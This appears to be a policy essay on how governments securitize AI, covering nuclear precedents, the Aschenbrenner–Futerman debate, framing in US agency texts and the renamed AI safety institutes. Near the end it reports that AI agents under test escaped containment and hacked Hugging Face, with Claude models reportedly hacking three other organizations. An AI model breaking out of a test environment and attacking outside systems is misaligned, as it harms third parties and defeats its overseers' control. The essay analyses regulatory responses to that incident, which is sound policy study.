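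Rivalry alone does not rule out agreement. Washington and Moscow were bitter Cold War rivals when they agreed on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and against biological weapons in 1972. But these treaties required fairly little of them. Both kept their nuclear arsenals under the first, and the United States had already given up its biological weapons for its own reasons before the second. Industry could replace ozone-damaging chemicals far more easily than the world can replace fossil fuels. A simpler explanation, that great powers give up things they can manage without, fits most of the ten cases about as well as Sears's does. AI promises large military and economic advantages, so on this explanation it resembles atomic energy much more than the ozone hole, however people describe it.

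Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, place more emphasis on the state system. They studied nuclear weapons and climate change and concluded that policymakers in a world of states tend to "eternalize" existential threats, which seems to mean accepting them as permanent. If they are right, persuading one set of leaders would not be enough, because their successors would face the same pressures.

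### The failure to control the atomic bomb

International control of atomic energy is the historical case closest to what many people want for AI. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before it accepted such controls. Each side asked the other to take the first risk, and by the end of the year the plan had little chance of being adopted.

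*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why states adopted nuclear weapons and still have them. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered all of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, and some wanted a world government. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. More than one government must accept a macrosecuritizing move for it to succeed, so Stalin's indifference could have defeated it even if Truman had been fully convinced.

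By the time people widely recognized the threat of nuclear weapons, social arrangements had formed around them, and getting rid of the weapons had become expensive and difficult. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control while it is new, but people then know too little about its effects to agree that it needs controlling.

The article's other explanation is that people think they benefit from the bomb. Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but if deterrence fails, the war will be far more destructive. The chance of failure may be low in any one year, but it accumulates. If it were 1 percent a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure within a century would be about 63 percent. Each generation gets most of the benefits and passes much of the expected harm on to later ones, which face the same temptation.

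Surveys during and after the Cold War found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them. But most did not name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it felt distant and they saw nothing they could do about it. The Americans in the Politico poll who saw a risk of AI destroying humanity may likewise believe in the threat without treating it as urgent.

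The author expects this pattern to recur if governments start cooling the planet artificially, but says only that it may apply to AI, because the danger from AI may change differently over time. Nuclear weapons remain dangerous as long as they exist. Many people who worry about superintelligence see it as a danger to be overcome once, by giving the system aims that suit human beings, after which no risk would accumulate. The author doubts that the difference is so clear, because making AI safe may be a long, untidy effort, more like fighting disease in general than eradicating polio, and a solution might not last. Developers could then face a risk that looks acceptable at every step, while each step earns them more money. That seems a fair description of how companies might behave, but the comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the risk per step being small. Someone who expects the first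 superintelligence to kill everyone would see little in common with eighty years of deterrence.

### Two ways of describing the AI threat

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by many leading researchers and company heads. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The referent object is humanity, and the statement names no enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count it as macrosecuritization because it invokes extinction and puts AI beside dangers that have justified exceptional measures. This classification may be generous, since the signers asked for priority without saying what anybody should do. That omission probably helped people who favored very different policies to sign.

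Chinese and Western scientists issued statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. They warned of catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity "within our lifetimes", but thought that technical research, combined with a prudent international governance regime, could reduce most of the risks and preserve AI's benefits. Like the extinction statement, this language conveys urgency, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that it is meant to put AI on governments' agendas without invoking extraordinary measures. The scientists' joint endorsement is evidence that the view that AI threatens all of humanity can gain support on both sides of the rivalry, at least among experts.

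Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of an OpenAI team working on the control of superintelligent AI, took another approach in his book-length essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024. According to Lawfare's summary, the essay forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do complex knowledge work at or above the human level, could arrive as soon as 2027, with superintelligence soon after. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Elsewhere he calls superintelligence a matter of national security and says the United States must win. He wants the government to lead an effort to build superintelligence, which he calls "the Project".

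This is a securitizing move. It also meets Buzan and Wæver's definition of macrosecuritization, because the free world is larger than any nation. Of their four candidates, it most resembles the Cold War. But the measures are national. The United States would lead, China is the main threat, and the Project would happen largely in secret.

### The argument over American leadership

Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which civilization never recovers), responded to Aschenbrenner's essay within weeks. Futerman noted that it mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to AGI's danger to humanity. Word counts are a crude measure of what an author cares about, but the rest of Futerman's criticism does not depend on them.

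Futerman mainly accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the dangerous world he claims to describe. Once leaders believe that national survival depends on superintelligence, they will race for it even if nobody is racing against them. For example, American officials in the 1950s worried about a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's atomic bomb effort had failed. A race would also rule out measures that might protect everyone, such as a pause or a single international project. If national security agencies took over the issue, scientists worried about safety could lose their influence, as happened to some of the physicists who had built the bomb.

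Futerman also sees a problem with timing. Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States can build up a lead and then use some of it to work on safety. Leaders would have to convince the country that its survival depended on speed, and then persuade it to slow down. Futerman thinks that desecuritization on demand is unlikely, and the missile gap and the Manhattan Project give his view some support. He also warns of war, because Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, and a nuclear-armed rival that believed this might attack before the Americans finished building it.

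Futerman thinks a moratorium is more realistic than Aschenbrenner allows. Nobody had superintelligence to give up when Futerman wrote, whereas the United States held the only atomic bombs when Baruch negotiated on its behalf. Rivals who are unsure of winning may also prefer that nobody wins. Futerman also argued that AGI might cost so much that only a heavily securitized state project could pay for it, so development would slow on its own without such a project. Private companies have since paid for very rapid progress, which weakens that argument.

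Aschenbrenner's case is compatible with concern for all of humanity. He thinks superintelligence would give whoever had it first a decisive economic and military advantage. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he fears that if China won, a stable totalitarian regime would rule the whole world. Such a regime might never end, because the technology that established it could also detect and defeat any opposition. He thinks aligning superintelligence with human intentions is hard but probably possible with enough resources. If he is right about that, the greater danger lies in who controls the technology, and protecting the free world is a way of protecting everyone. He says he favours democracies because he is uncertain which values are correct, and free societies let different ones flourish.

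He also argues against the proposed treaty. Governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate about its safety would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break the agreement in secret and would suspect the others of doing so. He argues that in a close race no country can risk stopping for safety, while a country with a comfortable lead can take the time. Because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the finished system, he wants much stronger security at American laboratories.

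The two men disagree mainly about how governments would behave. Futerman's proposal works only if rival governments give up the most valuable technology imaginable and verify that the others have done the same. Aschenbrenner's requires a government that has raced in the name of survival to choose to slow down once it is ahead. The failure of the Baruch plan is evidence against Futerman, although the American bomb monopoly makes it an imperfect precedent, and the Manhattan Project is evidence against Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner's position is the weaker one if AI is hard to make safe, because the country that wins the race is then in danger from its own system. If making AI safe is fairly easy, an unenforceable treaty is the greater worry.

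Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject because he founded an investment fund based on his forecast. The fund's size is more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. This interest does not refute anything he says, but audiences judge securitizing actors partly by what they stand to gain.

### National measures that protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the choice of referent object matters less than how a government describes the threat and which measures it takes. Suppose a government fears that AI will help somebody attack its people with biological weapons. It could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and tighten the screening of orders for DNA sequences that could be misused. The government would be acting for its own citizens, but people in other countries would also be safer because disease can cross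 borders. Other governments may share the motive, since none of them wants private groups to acquire the means of large-scale violence.

A measure aimed at a rival country can also protect against other threats. For example, Washington could make AI companies protect the weights of their most advanced models (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) to stop China from copying them. The same security would keep out terrorists and criminals. Aschenbrenner and Futerman both support improving such security, though Futerman thinks ordinary politics can provide it.

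Biological weapons are the main precedent. The United States ended its programme in order to reduce the chance that its adversaries would acquire such weapons, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that this lowered the risk of attack for the whole world. States first gave up their programmes on national security grounds and only then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that national securitization can help bring about macrosecuritization, because a government can mobilize its own agencies more easily than it can organize an international effort.

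This precedent is limited because, as Belfield points out, the Soviet Union cheated. The United States removed one source of danger by giving up its weapons, but neither that decision nor the treaty prevented the Soviet programme. A government can make its own laboratories safer without anybody's consent, but it needs a rival's cooperation or some means of coercion to protect people from the rival's laboratories.

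Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that other national measures would make everyone less safe. A government that mainly wants to beat its rivals is likely to militarize AI, spend more on the race and take less care. In the extreme case it might bomb another country's data centres to prevent that country from gaining an insurmountable advantage. Governments that worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI are more likely to help others, because those dangers affect every country. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues, in the context of nuclear weapons, that a state that neglects the survival of humanity undermines its own security too, since it would not outlive the catastrophe.

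The two American cases are better judged by which dangers each measure would reduce than by whether each speaker mentioned humanity. Biden's investment limits do not make American AI systems safer. Sanders's bill would immediately reduce the danger from American companies, but protection from AI developed elsewhere would depend on other governments agreeing to a ban.

### Who speaks for humanity?

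Sears wanted policymakers to adopt "existential security", a framework centred on humanity's survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome his attention to the subject but regard the framework as itself a securitizing move. Somebody has to decide what humanity is, what threatens it and which measures will save it. Since no institution represents everyone, they expect states and experts who already have power to make those decisions. The result could be a "global security elite" that pursues its own interests in humanity's name.

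They hold this suspicion because people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization have often excluded others as savages and used violence against them. Treating humanity as a single endangered population also hides differences in who creates a risk and who is most exposed to it. A few companies in a few countries create most of the risk from AI, but extinction would affect the whole world.

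Hobson and Corry are also uneasy about combining the language of security with the idea of risk. A threat such as an approaching army is direct, and the emergency can end when the army leaves. A risk is a set of conditions that might someday lead to harm, and such conditions are almost everywhere. If every possible cause of extinction justifies emergency measures, those measures have no obvious limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could let small groups destroy civilization. His discussion of how to prevent this leads to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

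The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which Sears counts as a success, is an example of unequal protection. It probably made the world safer, but it recognized five states as nuclear powers and called for all the others to go without nuclear weapons. A worldwide limit on AI could be unequal in the same way if it let the leading countries keep their most capable systems and stopped everyone else from catching up. A total ban on superintelligence, like the one Sanders wants, would be more equal on paper, but the countries able to inspect data centres and punish violators would have the most say over how it worked.

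Sears came to share some of these doubts. In correspondence that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his work had obscured differences between people. He thought different communities might put different threats first, and that calling existential risk a global priority required a truly global discussion.

Campaigners against nuclear weapons have made a less sweeping claim by talking about the suffering the weapons cause to people. Vuori reports that this seems to have done more than warnings about the end of civilization to bring about the 2017 treaty banning the weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. A similar approach to AI would begin with existing harms, such as those to children who use chatbots, and would give governments fewer grounds for claiming emergency powers. It would be hard to apply to extinction, because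 there would be no victims to testify before it happened.

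## Do security agencies and civilian agencies describe AI differently?

Official texts on AI differ widely in what sort of problem they describe, but it is much less certain that the type of institution explains the difference, because governments also give their institutions different subjects to write about. A defence ministry and a science agency could both warn that AI may help somebody build a biological weapon, but the ministry might describe a hostile laboratory and the agency a weakness in how companies test their models. If security and civilian institutions usually differ in this way, a government that decides who speaks about AI also influences what sort of problem people think AI is.

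### Threats and risks

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threats from risks, a distinction Hobson and Corry later applied to humanity's survival. Threat framing calls for defence against a direct cause of harm, while risk framing calls for changing the conditions that make harm possible. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) adds that a threat has a definite source and time frame, whereas a risk may come from several sources at an uncertain time, and nobody can respond to it directly.

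An official worried about a blackout might use threat framing and say that a hostile state is preparing to shut down the power grid with AI. Another official with the same worry might use risk framing and say that the grid runs on old software, that AI makes its flaws easier to find, and that operators should therefore repair the software and keep manual controls.

*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) used the distinction to study how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change. The table gives their framework as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted it for AI, with normal politics for comparison.

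| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The danger** | Something will directly harm a valued referent object, and may destroy it. | Certain conditions could lead to harm. | Officials can measure the problem and manage it. |
| **The action it calls for** | Defend against the outside threat. | Govern better, and make the referent object more resilient. | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another. |
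| **The measures it justifies** | Exceptional ones, including secrecy and action without the usual limits. | Precautionary ones, including safety margins. | Compromises with other goals. |

Precautionary measures can be severe. Morsut and Engen give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments imposed lockdowns and compulsory masks. They think people accepted these measures as legitimate because the authorities explained them openly. But a lockdown is also an extraordinary measure, so risk framing can evidently support such restrictions too.

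Scholars disagree about whether risk framing is a kind of securitization. Corry thinks it is something separate, with its own advantages and dangers. Rhinard and colleagues count it as securitization, and report cases of securitization that officials presented as "business as usual". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells follow them. Corry's usage is clearer for AI. Under the broader usage, a rule that companies must test their models could count as securitization merely because its drafters mention national security, even if legislators debated it for a year and nobody thought survival was at stake.

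### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the two framings in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organizations, independent experts and two news outlets, CNN and the *New York Times*. They found the government texts by searching departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They tried to include nuanced and contradictory views, but a search on those subjects will mostly find documents that use security language, so the results can't show how common such language is in everything the government writes about AI.

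They then labelled passages with codes for the ideas they found, such as "threat", "regulation" or "militarization". They took their first codes from securitization theory, added others after an initial reading, and ended with 30. They used the program Atlas.ti to count how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together, and then interpreted the counts in their political context. Across all the texts, the code "security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457 and "threat" 383.

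The pairs of codes fit the distinction between the framings, though not perfectly. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. "Risk" was the more common code, but even after adjusting for that, "regulation" was about three times as likely to appear with "risk" as with "threat". "Militarization" appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, which is nearly the same rate after adjustment. "Adversary" separates the texts far better, since it appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. A named enemy is therefore a better sign of threat framing than the word "threat".

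The main comparison is between Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it and the president. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60 percent in the order. "Regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. "Risk" accounted for 42.24 percent of the order's codings. The commission referred to China 696 times.

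Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that federal departments mostly describe AI as an exceptional risk to manage, while national security and defence bodies describe it as a threat, in line with their missions.

### The institution or the subject?

Two documents are weak support for that conclusion, particularly since they differ in many other ways. Presidents use executive orders to instruct departments, so an order on AI is bound to contain a lot about rules, while a commission writes a report to persuade. The two texts are also four years apart and date from different presidencies. The commission was a temporary advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, so it was hardly a typical security agency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also don't report checking whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes.

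The highest reported share of "militarization" is in a document from a civilian body, the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress and provides nonpartisan analysis to legislators. "Militarization" made up 43.7 percent of the codings in its 2020 report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, about four times the commission's share. An analyst who has to explain how armed forces use AI will write mostly about military matters, whether they work for a civilian agency or a security agency.

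Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found no enemy, military language or immediate threat in the State Department's September 2024 statement on AI, although the department's staff deal with rival governments every day. The statement was a speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken at an event on sustainable development.

Biden's executive orders allow a better comparison because the institution, the president and the type of document stay the same. His emergency order of August 2023, on investment in rivals' technology, used threat framing, as the emergency statute required. Less than twelve weeks later he signed an order mainly about AI that Americans build and use. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat that order as a model of risk framing.

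Even the Pentagon uses risk framing for the safety of its own systems, where hazards such as faulty vehicle brakes have little to do with an enemy. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite a Defense Department engineering standard whose instructions are to eliminate hazards where possible and minimize the risks that remain.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the administration's politics could also explain the difference in framing. Most of their threat-framed documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-framed ones from Biden's. But Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government was closer to risk framing, and they had too few texts to settle the question.

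On this evidence, the subject explains much, perhaps most, of the difference. The institution still matters, because governments decide which institution studies which subject. Congress chose the commission's subject when it put "National Security" in its name. A president who asks the Pentagon for a report on AI will probably receive one about adversaries, whether because of the Pentagon's habits or its instructions, but the cause matters to anyone who wants a different result. If instructions are responsible, a security agency told to study accidents will write about risks, and a civilian agency told to study China will write about threats. New instructions will change much less if habit is responsible.

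Nobody appears to have published a fair comparison of how security and civilian agencies describe AI. Such a comparison would use the same type of document, about the same AI danger, from the same year.

Counting words can also mislead because people can use the vocabulary of safety for military purposes. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". They say developers have taken over terms such as "safety case" but dropped their engineering meaning. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

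Engineers judge safety against a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed about one death a year for every 10,000 people. No such threshold exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers and AI safety organizations have used their own judgments instead, justifying them by an arms race with China and speeding AI into military use. This sweeping accusation covers people with very different aims. But if it is right about even some of them, a document that repeatedly mentions "risk" and "safety" could still help to militarize AI, and a count of codes would not reveal it.

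### What "safety" means in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official language across governments rather than across agencies. They collected policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's October 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each jurisdiction, they built a network of policy terms. Broadly, they linked two terms if they appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict.

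The simplest measure of a term's importance in such a network is degree centrality, the share of the other terms it is linked to. The highest-scoring term in the EU texts is "high-risk", at 0.367 (18 of the 49 other terms). In the American texts it is "risk", at 0.388 (19 of 49), and in the Chinese texts it is *anquan*, which means both safety and security, at 0.286 (14 of 49).

Guo and Zhang also calculated eigenvector centrality, which is high for a term linked to other well-connected terms. They take it as a sign of how each government exercises power. The top term in the EU is "conformity assessment" (0.455), the check that a product meets the rules before it goes on sale. In the United States, the leading terms are education (0.437), employment and finance (both 0.401), which are areas of life in which people use AI. In China, the leading terms are generated content (0.484) and its labelling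 (0.460), which concern what AI systems produce.

Finally, they looked at which words are most strongly associated with "safety", on a scale where 0 means two words appear together no more often than chance and 1 means they always appear together. The strongest association is with "health" in the EU (0.517), "robustness" in the United States (0.383) and "stability" in China (0.242). They conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. Governments that promise "AI safety" may therefore mean different things by it.

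The European result is the best supported, because the EU texts use "health" 83 times, mostly near "safety". The American result is fragile. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-word window along each text, so a word that occurs once appears in 15 windows. They list exactly 15 windows each for "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts, which suggests that each word occurs only once. "Finance" occurs six times, and a few sentences that list finance, employment and education together could account for its high score.

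The findings also depend on which texts were sampled. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so its drafters had little reason to mention enemies. The United States would look much less like a manager of everyday risks if the sample included texts from the national security commission and the Congressional Research Service. Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have already securitized AI, although checking a product before sale is normal politics. Their study makes it plausible that governments describe a new problem in terms their institutions already use, but it cannot show whether a defence ministry and a civilian regulator in the same country would describe AI differently.

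In some countries, official language may reveal little about how far the state treats AI as a security matter. *Securitising AI* (Seloom, 2025) examines national strategies, surveillance systems and the management of major events in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. These governments link AI to both modernization and regime survival, and use it for predictive policing and biometric surveillance. Seloom argues that exceptional measures have become a normal part of administration there. This fits Bigo's view that the routine work of security professionals can matter more than speeches.

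### Two institutes change their names

In 2025 Britain and the United States each renamed the civilian body that tests advanced AI for the government, and both dropped the word "safety" from the name. The renamings are useful evidence because each body stayed in the same part of government while its official description changed.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and would assess AI risks with the Ministry of Defence's science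 laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. He also warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. Danger from the models themselves involves no enemy, so Kyle was still partly using risk framing even though he had put "security" in the institute's name.

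The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interprets the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence and national security. The partnership had a narrower stated purpose, which was for the defence laboratory to help assess what AI can do. Kyle's letter describes that collaboration as already under way. The formal remit changed mainly by excluding some social harms and adding more work on crime.

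The new name did not bring new legal powers either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute still can't compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. But the institute has moved closer to the rest of the security establishment. In October 2026 it issued a joint announcement with the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The announcement's title, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), combines the vocabulary of both framings. If agencies increasingly write together, it will become harder to tell which agency chose the language.

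On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The tasks he gave the centre still include evaluating "adversary AI systems" and looking for hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence in them, although his complaint sounds like an argument for desecuritization.

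The centre also had commercial tasks. It would be industry's main contact in the government, resist foreign regulation that it considered burdensome to American companies, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. It would also continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the earlier institute had concentrated on understanding risks and giving guidance on reducing them.

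Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed it, saying the core mission stayed the same under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie is right that testing continued, but the list of tasks supports Carvao. A body that only studied risks would have no reason to fight foreign regulation or measure international competition.

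The American case suggests that a civilian institution won't necessarily keep to risk framing. The centre stayed in the same standards agency, but a new administration told it to study adversaries within five months of taking office. Its description may change again. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in the same agency. By November 2026 the existing centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although they still formally worked for the Commerce Department.

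## Do they respond to AI dangers differently?

Agencies that describe a danger differently may still respond to it in much the same way. In 2026 several public bodies had to deal with real problems caused by advanced AI systems, which allows a comparison of their actions as well as their language. None of them declared an emergency over these events, but a body that did would work through the same kinds of laws, staff and habits, so the comparison gives some idea of what different bodies would do with emergency powers.

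In 2026, the US Commerce Department, a civilian body, forced an American company to withdraw two AI models. When three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, they issued an advisory. These events fit badly with what many people would expect, which is that a security agency acts quickly, secretly and by force, and a civilian one acts slowly, in public and subject to appeal.

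### How an institution shapes its measures

Suppose a president declares an emergency because AI systems have become very good at finding flaws in banking software, and puts one agency in charge. If that agency were a bank regulator, it could order banks to repair their systems. An export-control office could instead restrict who receives the AI models, and a prosecutor could look for someone to charge. Each would start with its existing legal powers, and the declaration would only add to them.

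The agency's staff would also affect the result. Intelligence analysts will probably ask who is behind an attack, while engineers ask why a safeguard failed. An agency with neither must rely on the company's account or its own impressions. In June 2026, PYMNTS reports, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the Trump administration had hired none of the experts it needed and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving AI models.

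An intelligence agency may know about a foreign operation that no regulator has heard of, but it often can't publish the evidence without exposing its source. Outsiders then have to take the agency's conclusion on trust, and the accused have little evidence to respond to.

Finally, agencies answer to different people. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contrasts commercial AI, whose makers face regulators and public opinion, with AI built for the state, whose makers work in secret and answer to the government. The paper describes types of AI programme, but the contrast is useful for agencies too. A state attorney general who sues a company has to persuade a judge and, in most states, stand for election. An intelligence chief answers mainly to the president and to legislators who meet in private.

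Didier Bigo's work on Europe's police, border and intelligence services connects these mechanisms. He argued that professionals in these services compete for money and authority, and tend to define threats in terms of what they can already manage rather than simply finding a threat and then looking for a way to deal with it. Migration came to look like a security problem partly because these services had databases, checkpoints and surveillance for sorting and tracking people.

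Bigo's argument predicts that a cybersecurity agency will treat AI as a hacking problem and an export-control office will treat it as a problem of foreign access. The argument is hard to test because governments also assign problems to the agencies with suitable tools. The coast guard handles smuggling by sea, for example, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of bureaucratic competition. Cases in which an agency uses a tool that fits the problem poorly are more revealing.

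### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three other organizations during tests, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

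The incident is useful for comparison because many officials had to react to the same facts at about the same time. It also offered few targets for the usual instruments of security policy, because there was no foreign enemy, the company responsible was American, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

### The states go to court

State attorneys general acted first. In August a coalition of them demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General wrote that the company's failure to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states". Alabama followed on 24 August with a subpoena, a legal order to provide information, which its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

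California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, relied on its unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Neither law is specific to AI. He asked the court to impose civil penalties, order changes to how OpenAI works, and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

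Bonta argues in his complaint that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismisses popular talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

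The complaint does, however, quote current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That warning comes close to the grammar of security because it invokes both survival and urgency. Yet Bonta asked a judge for remedies that a company might also face for polluting a river.

### Brussels asks for information

The European Commission was about to gain new powers when the incident happened. From 2 August its AI Office could demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models, evaluate those models and fine companies that break the EU's AI Act. Officials may also question staff and order changes, and the Commission has opened confidential channels for reporting violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The unit with these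 powers is small for supervising several of the world's richest technology companies. The Next Web reported just before the powers took effect that it had 36 people, while Fortune (2026) gave the number of new staff as 38.

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organizations in the EU. A spokesperson said in December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. A company that broke the rules could have to pay up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

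It is uncertain whether the act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. When the inquiry became public in October, lawyers disputed whether the law covered the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, it will be treating an attack on one company as a question about the quality of another company's risk assessment, which is the kind of question the act equips it to answer.

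### Washington has trouble finding a law

The White House was monitoring the incident two days after OpenAI's announcement (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The FBI, which is both a police force and a domestic intelligence agency, declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Someone had already alerted the bureau by the time OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

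The FBI may have done a great deal since then or almost nothing. Such comparisons are generally difficult because civilian regulators usually announce their actions and security agencies often don't. The public record of the July incident consists almost entirely of civilian responses, but it can't show that the security agencies did less.

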